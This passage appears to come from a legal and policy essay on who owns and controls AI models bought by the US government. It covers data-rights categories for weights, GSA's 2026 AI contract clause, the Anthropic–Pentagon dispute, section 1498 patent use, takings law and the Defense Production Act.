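| Technical data | Internal government use, with wider rights in data needed for operation | Limited rights, or unlimited rights in data needed for operation |
| A database that is neither | Only what the contract grants | Only what the contract grants |

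Restricted rights in a frontier model would be close to useless to the government. They bar use by more than one terminal or processor at a time unless the contract allows it. That rule suits a desktop program, but a large model runs across many chips and serves many people at once. Limited rights contain no such restriction, so a government user could be better off if privately developed weights counted as technical data.

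The government could gain much more from that classification. It gets unlimited rights in technical data necessary for the "installation, operation, maintenance, or training" of what it buys, whoever paid for development. Training here means teaching people to use equipment. A model can't operate without its weights, so an official could argue that the government may copy and release them without restriction. A developer would reply that the rule covers manuals and similar information, while weights are the working part of the product. The developer seems to have the better argument, but Evans and Conroy report that the department has interpreted operating data extremely broadly in the past.

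Classification also matters when the government pays to modify a commercial model. If the weights are software, the commercial licence still governs, so the $5 million fine-tuning could give the government no automatic rights. If they are technical data, the ordinary funding rules apply to the part the government paid for, and it could receive unlimited rights in the modification. Weights are probably better classified as software, but a developer with a billion-dollar model would be unwise to leave the classification out of the contract.

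Training code is plainly software. The written recipe for training a model probably is too, because the definition of software includes algorithms and processes that would let someone recreate the software. If an official classified the recipe as technical data, it might count as detailed process data, which the rule on operating data excludes. Privately developed methods therefore get fairly strong protection under either classification.

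The rules are less clear about datasets. Evans and Conroy classify them as databases, which can count as technical data when their contents are scientific or technical. A collection of flight recordings would probably qualify, while a collection of benefit claims might fall outside the Defense Department's rules. Rights in a dataset can be valuable even without the model, because an agency can use the data to train its own competing model.

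### A licence without a copy

Data rights determine what the government may do with software, but they do not oblige the contractor to deliver it. The Defense Department's Data Rights Team (2014), in *Better Buying Power*, told programme managers that the standard clauses "do not require delivery" and that access alone might not protect the government's interests. The 2026 rules still direct contracting officers to specify each item they want delivered and, where practicable, to get a separate price for it.

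If the Air Force paid for an entire new model and got unlimited rights, but its contract required only a connection to the developer's servers, it would have the legal right to copy, modify and publish the weights but would not have a copy of them. A licence on the summing amplifier did not have this weakness, because the patent was public.

The rules contain a partial remedy called deferred ordering. If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the government can order software created under the contract until three years after it accepts the other goods or the contract ends, whichever is later. This could cover the Air Force's new model but would not cover a base model that the developer had made earlier. For a fine-tuned model, the developer might argue that only the change in the weights was created under the contract, and deliver a file that can't be used without the base model.

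Older weapons programmes show why this matters. Trope quotes a 2006 report by Congress's auditors on the C-17 transport aircraft. The Air Force wanted its own depots to maintain the aircraft but lacked the necessary rights to technical data, and some suppliers declined to provide the data. The Air Force at least had the aircraft, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change or withdraw the model itself.

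The department acknowledges in its 2025 guidance that it may buy AI as a service, which Trope takes to mean that it may be unable to alter the model directly. Yet retraining is one of the guidance's main concerns. Trope counts nine references to it in fifteen pages, and criticises the guidance for not specifying whether the developer, the department or another contractor would do the work. If the government received a copy with restricted rights, it could at least modify the software. A commercial licence might forbid that, and a customer that can only connect to the model needs the developer's cooperation whatever the licence allows.

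Developers have good reason to resist delivery. The department requires outside recipients of restricted software to accept limits on its use and disclosure, but each additional copy could be stolen or carelessly leaked. The government will probably demand more copies nevertheless. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* predicts a renewed focus on delivery as the department tries to avoid depending on single suppliers.

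### Agreements outside the standard rules

The Defense Department can set aside nearly all of these defaults by using an "other transaction" agreement, a binding agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress has authorised the department to use such agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work. Trope notes that they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the department's supplement to it, so they need not contain the clauses those rules require. Lawyers generally understand them to fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act too, which covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements.

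The parties can therefore negotiate patents, weights, methods and delivery from scratch. The developer could keep everything and provide a service. Or the department could get a copy of the weights on its own computers, with permission to retrain the model but not to show it to another company. A department that cares more about continuity than ownership might give up any claim to patents in exchange for that copy.

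This freedom makes omissions riskier. If a standard contract for non-commercial software doesn't mention weights, an official can still argue that they fall into one of the default categories. An other transaction agreement without a data-rights clause provides no default categories.

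## What do government AI contracts already say about ownership?

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the standing contracts that federal agencies use to buy ordinary goods and services, including chatbots. In 2026 it wrote a clause for those contracts, 552.239-7001, that directly addresses fine-tuned models, a model's outputs and the developer's earlier work. GSA published drafts in March and June, and the final text took effect on 19 October. Both drafts gave the government title to custom work but left the base model, usually by far the most valuable part, with the developer.

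### The March draft

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government ownership of "Custom Developments", meaning modifications that a company made specifically for the government under the contract, including changes to a model through training or fine-tuning. The government would also have owned everything it put into the system and nearly everything the system produced for it. The company would have kept its base models, along with anything it had before the contract or developed independently without using the government's confidential information or specifications.

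GSA's March draft proposed a title policy for custom work, but GSA wanted custom models for the government's exclusive use, whereas Kilgore wanted government-owned inventions to be open to every manufacturer. Developers would have had to treat custom models as the government's confidential information. They could have used them only to carry out the contract, under a licence that the government could revoke, and would have had to delete their copies at the end unless the government directed otherwise. Under OSRD's long form, even a contractor that declined to patent an invention kept a continuing licence to use it. The March draft was closer to the strictest atomic contracts, which combined government title with secrecy.

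If the Department of Veterans Affairs had paid a developer to fine-tune a model on benefit claims under these terms, the department would have owned the result, and the developer could not have sold it to an insurance company. But if the fine-tuning had changed the original weights directly, the department's model would have been inseparable from the developer's base model. The department's right to use the base model would have lasted only as long as the contract, so once the contract ended, the department could have owned a model that it had no right to run.

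The government might not have had a copy of the custom model either. The draft required developers to provide tools for exporting the government's data, conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, but it did not list a custom model's weights. An agency that wanted the weights would have been wise to ask for them separately. If the developer did not deliver them, ownership would mainly have let the government stop the developer from reusing the model.

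The draft's licence to use the developer's system was irrevocable and royalty-free, and it covered "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It therefore allowed a wider range of uses than the long form's defence licence, but its term was much shorter, because OSRD's licences did not end with the contract.

GSA also proposed that the system "must not refuse" a request because of the developer's discretionary policies, although the developer would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. Presumably, a developer would have had to switch off an external filter that blocked a lawful request but could have left in place a refusal trained into the model. The two could be hard to tell apart in practice, because a user sees only that the system has refused.

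Owning the outputs could also have let an agency help a rival developer. Developers' terms of service often forbid customers to train a competing model on the answers they receive, but the March draft overrode conflicting commercial terms. An agency could therefore have argued that it was free to give its stored answers to a rival as training data. The rival would have learned something about how the first model behaved without seeing its weights.

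The draft's ownership and licence provisions were defaults that an agency and a contractor could agree to change for a particular order, so a developer with something the government badly wanted could have bargained for better terms.

### Why contractors objected

GSA's standing contracts normally incorporate a company's own commercial licence, adjusted for federal law. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the March draft did not mention that licence and replaced it with an "extremely broad" intellectual property provision. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the wide licence and the ban on refusals among the main practical problems for companies that sell commercial AI with built-in content controls.

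The law firm Jones Walker thought the draft's ownership terms could reasonably be read to cover contractors' background property and commercial models. That reading was a little pessimistic about base models, which the draft expressly left with their owners. But the companies had a stronger point about other material they brought to a contract.

Many AI products use retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Suppose an engineering company sells an agency a chatbot that retrieves passages from the company's repair manuals. An answer might reproduce half a page of a manual that took the company years to write. The March draft gave the government ownership of the answer and did not clearly exclude the company's text inside it. Companies made a similar complaint in 1940 about their earlier investments.

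The March draft was also awkward for resellers, which contract with GSA to sell access to models that other companies build and operate. The draft made the reseller responsible for the developer's compliance and had it assign to the government any rights that either company obtained in government data. A reseller can promise this, but it can't transfer the developer's rights, and the government has no contract with the developer.

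### What GSA withdrew in June

GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and published a revised draft on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The revised draft dropped the licence for any lawful government purpose. The new licence was strictly limited to the scope of the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. An agency that had bought a model to summarise correspondence could no longer rely on the clause to use it for investigating fraud.

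The June draft also introduced the term "Background Data" for a contractor's existing reference materials, knowledge bases and other property that a system might draw on through retrieval. The contractor would keep ownership of the base model and of this material in its original form. This solved much of the repair-manual problem, but left some doubt about who would own an answer that paraphrased the manual or combined it with the agency's own records.

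However, the law firm PilieroMazza notes that under GSA's June draft the government would still have owned Custom Developments, and the contractor would have received only a limited licence to use them for the contract. The draft also kept the ban on training models with government data, which could be a bigger loss for a developer than title to one fine-tuned model. Pfizer benefited from its wartime penicillin work mainly through what it learned, and a developer that can't train on the data it handles for an agency will learn less from the contract.

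GSA got more than 75 comments over the summer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the protection for contractors' property, but wanted GSA to narrow the government's ownership further. BSA, which represents software companies, still thought the draft significantly impeded contractors' rights. It asked GSA to widen the exception for commercial products and leave retrieval systems and knowledge bases out of the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also raised concerns about protecting existing property in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, participants at a July listening session questioned the breadth of "custom development" and the ownership of outputs derived from a company's own material.

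That term is broad enough that it could cover changes companies routinely make to commercial products for their customers. If an agency asks for different instructions for the model, a connection to its document store and a new warning message, each could count as a configuration made specifically for the government. A company that did the same work for a bank the following month might have to show that it had not copied the agency's version.

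Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the argument extended beyond ownership, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the requirement for "unbiased" models.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a permanent rule, so a developer may have to negotiate the same terms again.

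The clause applies when the government buys a product that has a large language model as an important feature and sends government data through that model. It does not normally apply when a contractor only uses AI internally. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, including licences that users accept by clicking a button.

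The final text's terms on background material are more favourable to contractors than the June draft's. Wiley reports that Background Data now includes intellectual property that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract. This is close to OSRD's long form, which also excluded inventions that a contractor developed independently during the contract. A developer that uses its own money to improve its retrieval library during a contract now has a good argument that the improvement is Background Data.

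The definition of outputs is also narrower. It excludes a contractor's Background Data, other companies' proprietary data, and technical information that the system generates about its own operation. The engineering company's manual therefore doesn't become a government output just because the chatbot quoted it. But GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. This might include a log showing that an agency had suddenly begun asking about one foreign port, but probably not a developer's count of the words it processed.

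Will's account of the final clause does not mention who owns a fine-tuned model or how far the government's licence extends. The June draft can't settle either point, because GSA changed the clause substantially over the summer and did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison. The first revision kept government ownership of custom work, but the second may not have. A developer negotiating an order should check GSA's memorandum, RGO-2026-01, for the terms on ownership and licence scope, and should specify both in the order.

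The government did gain one power that affects a contract's value. It may now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but said that parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

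### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

GSA published its March draft a week after the government broke with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over nearly identical contract language. In July 2025 the Defense Department had announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic was willing to support most military work but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

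In late February the department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept use for all lawful purposes. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) includes the ultimatum in the background to GSA's draft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. He wrote that it had also threatened to force the removal of the exceptions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that its model was essential.

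Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The government chose to exclude the company rather than compel it. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

Anthropic then challenged the government in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., later backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes that decision to a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The article suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicising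 disputes with the department.

The dispute was about how the department could use Claude, not who owned it. The department wanted to use the model without Anthropic's two exceptions, and Anthropic could have allowed that while keeping title to everything. Even if Anthropic had transferred title to every model it fine-tuned for the department, they would still have had the same argument about surveillance.

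OSRD's contractors could not make that argument, because the long form's licence covered every defence purpose. Bell Labs, for example, could not have licensed a gun director for defending cities but withheld it from offensive operations. That was easier to accept when the product was a machine that the Army could order from any factory. Anthropic, by contrast, was supplying a continuing service, in which its staff maintained the model and its training determined what the model would refuse.

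Ownership still affected each side's bargaining position. If the department had held a copy of the weights and the right to modify them, it could have tried to train the model to stop refusing requests without Anthropic's help. With only a licence to use the model for all lawful purposes, it would have had a legal claim against Anthropic if the model refused a request, but no way to make the model comply.

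### Agreements with few public ownership terms

The full texts of the four Defense Department agreements from 2025 are not public. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year "other transaction" agreement to develop prototypes, so the standard clauses on patents and data rights are not required. The announcements gave the maximum value and general purpose of the work, but not who would own a prototype or whether the department could have a copy.

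OpenAI published extracts from its 2026 agreement for classified networks that cover permitted use, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety systems. This suggests that the department did not receive a copy of the weights to run independently, but it doesn't establish who owns any custom work.

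GSA's agreement with OpenAI is more clearly a purchase of access. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agreement runs for 27 months, gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models, and charges them by usage. An agency that only asks the model questions may produce valuable records but is unlikely to produce a new model for anyone to own.

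The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to OSRD's work. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to build AI for scientific research using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The order required the Secretary of Energy to establish "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that AI directs. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the announcement did not include ownership terms.

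These terms could be difficult to write. Suppose a company's model proposes a new battery material, a national laboratory's robots make it, and government scientists work out why it performs well. The company can claim the model as background, and the laboratory can claim the experimental data. American patent law does not recognise an AI system as an inventor, so there may be no patent on the material to divide unless a person contributed enough to count as one. OSRD's radar patent programme had to divide inventions among several employers, but each invention had a human inventor.

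The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, not a purchase. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments transfers title to a model or gives the government a licence to use one.

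### How the bargaining compares with 1940

In both 1940 and 2026, the government replaced its first terms after companies would not accept them, but it made different concessions. NDRC gave contractors first claim to title and kept a lasting licence for defence. In June 2026, GSA protected background material and gave up its wide licence, but still claimed title to custom work. GSA conceded most on the terms that affected developers' existing products, which were worth far more to them than a model fine-tuned for one agency.

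Refusal also had different results for a group of companies than for one acting alone. GSA revised its clause after trade associations and law firms had objected publicly for months. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms largely alone and lost the customer. Kreeger had advised the government to hire the second-best company when the leader refused its terms, and in 2026 the department could turn to OpenAI almost immediately. In 1940 NDRC wanted particular laboratories for particular problems, so it was less able to use competition between suppliers as leverage.

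The largest difference is what the government was buying. OSRD bought new research, so Kilgore could reasonably argue that the public had already paid for the inventions. A GSA customer mostly pays to use a model that a company developed for the commercial market. By Kilgore's reasoning, the customer has a fair claim to the fine-tuning it has paid for in full, but almost none to the base model. His argument would be much stronger for the Defense Department's prototypes or for a new scientific model under the Genesis Mission, where public money may pay for the research itself and the ownership terms are hardest to find.

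## What could the government take without the developer's agreement?

The terms each side will accept in a negotiation depend on what happens if the talks fail. If Bell Labs had refused to license the summing amplifier to the Army, the Army could still have ordered the circuit from another factory, and Bell Labs could only have sued the government for compensation. If the Army had expected a court to award $5 million and the lawsuit to cost it another $1 million, it would have had no reason to pay more than $6 million for a licence.

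A developer with secret weights is in a much stronger position than a patent holder, because the law that lets the government use patents without the owner's agreement doesn't cover trade secrets. The government can pressure a developer in other ways, but the main one, the Defense Production Act, expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### Patents: use now, pay later

The rule on patents is in section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code. If the government, or a contractor working for it with its consent, uses a patented invention without a licence, the owner's only remedy is to sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner can't sue the contractor or get an injunction to stop the use.

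Before 1910, according to Chappell and Kenyon's *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime*, a patent owner could sue the government's suppliers, and even stop them, but could not sue the government itself unless it had agreed to pay or Congress had passed a special act. Both men had been wartime patent officials, Chappell for the Navy and Kenyon for the Army. An act of 1910 let owners sue the government but left its suppliers exposed. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that a company could still sue a shipbuilder that was making destroyers for the Navy.

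On 20 April 1918 Franklin Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that an injunction could hold up vital supplies. That July, Congress removed the patent owner's remedies against the supplier.

The government then took more than two decades to pay for what it had used. The last court case over patents in the Army's First World War purchases ended on 4 December 1944, 26 years after the armistice. By Chappell and Kenyon's count, the court awarded less than $2.9 million in such cases. A separate claims office paid about $13.5 million to German, Austrian and Hungarian owners, whose claims covered some 6,000 patents.

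Royalties on properly licensed patents became a larger worry in the Second World War because companies had agreed the rates in peacetime and the payments grew with military orders. Royalties under one licence for rotary-wing aircraft rose from $20,000 in 1938 to $12 million in 1943. The Royalty Adjustment Act of October 1942 let the War and Navy Departments reduce excessive royalties, and the patent owner could sue the government for any further amount that was fair.

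The departments preferred to negotiate, and their legal powers probably helped them reach agreements. About 165 contracts, covering nearly the whole electronics industry, gave the government free use of the companies' communications patents for the rest of the war. In return, the government promised not to make the companies cover its losses from patent claims. Chappell and Kenyon report an estimate that royalties would otherwise have cost substantially more than $30 million a year at the peak of production.

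Many licence agreements also included fees for drawings, technical information or engineers' help. The departments concluded that the 1942 act did not let them reduce those fees, so even in wartime they had power over the price of patents but not of know-how.

### The vaccine suits

Section 1498 protects a contractor only when its work is "for the Government", and a dispute over COVID-19 vaccines has put the meaning of that phrase before an appeals court. In August 2020 the Army agreed to buy up to 500 million doses from Moderna in a contract that authorised the company to use any patented invention. The Army eventually paid about $8.2 billion. Arbutus and Genevant, which held patents on the fat particles that carry the vaccine into cells, sued Moderna in 2022.

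The trial judge accepted that the government had consented to any infringement, but held that a dose was "for the Government" only if the government itself was the intended recipient. That ruling protected Moderna for the roughly six million doses given to federal employees and left it liable for the other 494 million, which went to the public.

The government took Moderna's side on appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) argues that the government decides what it needs, and that a purchase for free public distribution is still a government purchase. It also warns that contractors exposed to injunctions and triple damages would charge more or decline government contracts.

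Moderna has agreed to pay $950 million to settle the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). It will pay up to $1.3 billion more if the appeals court upholds the ruling on section 1498. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that the court heard the case on 5 November 2026 and that one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine work wasn't for the government.

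Contractor immunity from patent suits worked better for a product that the government kept. In February 2026 the same appeals court upheld that immunity for AeroVironment, which had developed NASA's Mars helicopter. According to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026), the suit also covered an Earth-based copy called Terry.

If the trial judge's reading stands, an AI developer would be safe from patent suits over a model that Air Force staff use, but might not be if the health department bought the same model and offered it free to patients. A patent licence held by the government may not protect the developer either. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna failed to escape a suit by Northwestern University when it relied on the university's patent licence to the government.

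### Why the rule stops at secrets

Another part of section 1498 treats copyright in much the same way. If the government copies protected software without permission, the owner can sue for money but can't stop the copying. The section also covers plant varieties and the layouts of computer chips but does not mention trade secrets.

Section 1498 leaves out most of what a frontier developer has, since patents and copyright give weights little protection. The Army could authorise a rival laboratory to use a patented training method and pay the owner later. If the developer had kept the method secret, the rival would have no published description to work from. The statute lets the government use what it can already see or copy, but does not require anyone to hand over files.

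A developer that has delivered its weights is in a weaker position. Suppose the Air Force has a copy on its own computers, under a licence for maintenance work only, and starts using it to plan missions. The developer could sue for breach of contract or for a taking of property, but it would probably get money rather than an order to stop. Delivery therefore gives the government some of the same freedom to use secret weights that section 1498 gives it to use patented inventions, even for purposes the licence doesn't permit.

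### When taking a secret requires payment

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on research data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get permission to sell its pesticides. Federal law let the EPA publish some of the data and consider the data when it assessed competitors' products.

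The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. It reasoned that the value of a secret lies in the owner's ability to exclude others, which disclosure destroys. But it did not hold that every disclosure was a taking. It asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could it claim a taking? |
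|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy, and no use for a competitor's benefit without permission | Yes, for data it had marked as trade secrets |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, on terms Monsanto knew | No |

The last group matters most for AI. Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell, so the government owed it nothing. A developer that signs a contract allowing an agency to share its weights would have an even weaker claim.

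Congress might go further and make every developer deposit a copy of its weights before selling a model. The government would rely on *Monsanto*, but the developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to set aside. The Court rejected the argument that permission to sell raisins was a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for growers' property. A deposit would be easier to defend if inspectors kept the weights secret and used them only for safety tests than if the Defense Department could use them in its own work.

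The government needs legal authority to take property, even if it pays for it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because no statute gave him that power. A developer could therefore sue to stop an official from taking its weights without legal authority. If Congress had authorised the taking, the developer would normally have to give up the weights and sue for compensation.

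### What would the weights be worth?

Courts usually award the market value of what the government takes, on the date it takes it. Because they measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, a developer would not receive more compensation if its model helped to win a war.

There is no ordinary market in frontier weights, so a court would have to use something else. The training cost is an obvious candidate, but it can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on a model and expects $3 billion in profit from it over the next two years, including $200 million from the Defense Department:

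| What the government does with its copy | What the developer loses | Rough loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it in secret for its own defence work | Profit on sales to the department | $200 million |
| Gives it to a rival contractor for defence work | The same profit, plus some commercial business if the rival learns from the copy | Between $200 million and $3 billion |
| Publishes it | Nearly all the profit, and perhaps some from later models | About $3 billion or more |

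Compensation based on training cost would overpay the developer in the first case and badly underpay it in the last. The profit forecast would be open to dispute, because a competitor's better model might have made the weights nearly worthless within a year.

A developer could cite one wartime case to support a claim for more than the value of a single copy. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, from 1942 to 1946 and offered rent for the building and machines. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could also recover for the customers it lost because it couldn't serve them while the Army had the plant. An AI developer that kept its own copy would lose fewer customers than the laundry did, unless the developer's competitors obtained the government's copy.

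The uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle. The government would risk a very large bill, and the developer might wait years for a payment far below its own estimate.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President require a company to accept defence orders and put them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. Before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence. A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime.

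Title III mostly lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, and buy or promise to buy what they produce. The Defense Department has requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would use DPA money to increase petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The government could use these powers to help finance a data centre or to buy a model, but only if the developer agreed.

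Title II of the original act also let the government requisition property. Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving act therefore gives the President strong powers over a company's orders but no express power to seize its property.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act had already lapsed in October and November 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders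 under existing ones.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031 but limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The limit might not restrain a determined President much, because Presidents declare national emergencies often and can keep them in force for years.

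### Could an order reach the weights?

The Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) sees little doubt that the government can demand faster access to a service the company already sells. He thinks it would be harder to require the same service without the company's restrictions on use, and harder still to require a retrained model.

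The government could argue that removing the restrictions would change only the contract, since it would still be asking for the same Claude with the same weights. Title I of the DPA lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that no customer gets Claude without them. The DPA regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, although courts have barely tested that power.

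A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who claim very large powers under vague statutes. Anthropic might also argue that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech by making it build a model that expresses values it rejects. It is unclear whether courts would accept this argument.

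The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act was written to let the government direct companies' production.

An order to deliver weights would fall somewhere between these demands. The weights already exist, so the developer would not have to build anything. The act defines materials to include products, items of supply and related technical information, so the government could reasonably argue that the text covers weights. That argument would be strongest against a developer that already installs its model on customers' computers.

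A developer that sells only access could object to an order for the weights on the ground that it has never supplied them to anyone. It could also argue that an order to hand over a permanent copy of its main asset would be a requisition, a power Congress allowed to expire in 1953. The second argument seems stronger, because under a priority order the government normally buys a company's output and leaves the company with what it needs to make more. Even if the order were lawful, the developer could claim compensation for the trade secret. An order for computing time in a data centre would raise far fewer problems, since the allocation power was designed for sharing out scarce capacity.

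The threat can be useful to the government even if nobody knows whether a court would uphold the order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that the possibility of such authority can be enough to get agreement. But a threat to use the authority in an untested way can also fail. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert named Dodge as saying that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. In the Anthropic dispute, the threat did not produce agreement, and the government apparently dropped it, according to Lawfare.

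### The atomic precedent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than the DPA and applied to people who had never signed a government contract. It banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material, the fuel of atomic bombs, or for using that material in a weapon. It also revoked existing patents on such inventions, in return for just compensation.

If an invention also had other uses, its owner kept the patent but could not enforce it against atomic weapons work. For example, the owner of a patent on a pump seal could keep competitors from using the seal in oil refineries, but not from using it to make bomb fuel. For peaceful atomic energy, the Atomic Energy Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and let others use it for a reasonable royalty. This resembled the compulsory licensing that Kilgore had proposed in 1942 for war production.

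A Patent Compensation Board heard the claims for payment. Under the act, the commission could consider how useful and novel the invention was, how much it had cost the owner, and how much of it federal research had funded. The best-known claim came from the physicist Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome, who had a 1940 American patent on using slow neutrons to produce nuclear reactions. The government settled with them for $300,000 in 1953. That was a modest price for a method its plutonium reactors depended on, which suggests that inventors can expect little when the government controls the only lawful market.

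Congress relaxed these rules in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power, but the ban on patents for atomic weapons is still in force.

The act is only a partial precedent for taking private rights. Most of the important wartime inventors worked for contractors, and the government already had the right to title under contracts it had converted to the short form. The act mainly took rights those contracts had not covered, so the government paid little compensation.

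A ban on patents would also have very little effect on an AI developer that relies on secrecy. The act's treatment of fissionable material is a better comparison for weights. Congress made the commission the owner of all such material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it, again with compensation for private owners. A similar law for AI might make the government the owner of any weights above some level of capability. But in 1946 the government had built the bomb plants itself, whereas private companies have paid for today's frontier models, so Congress would now have to take and pay for some of the most valuable property in the economy.

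### Taking shares instead

Most 2026 proposals for public ownership concern shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) that summer. According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu 2026), the bill would claim 50 per cent of every "systemically important" company in the industry, from model developers to chip makers, and use the proceeds to pay every American annually. A few weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly proposed a government stake to Trump administration officials.

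Altman's offer would not raise the question of a taking, because a company can give or sell shares voluntarily. If Congress claimed half of a company without paying, its shareholders would almost certainly sue. Giving the government half by issuing new shares would require doubling the number of shares, which would halve each existing shareholder's portion. Supporters might defend the claim as a tax, which does not require compensation, but a tax of that size on a few selected companies would be a new test for the courts.

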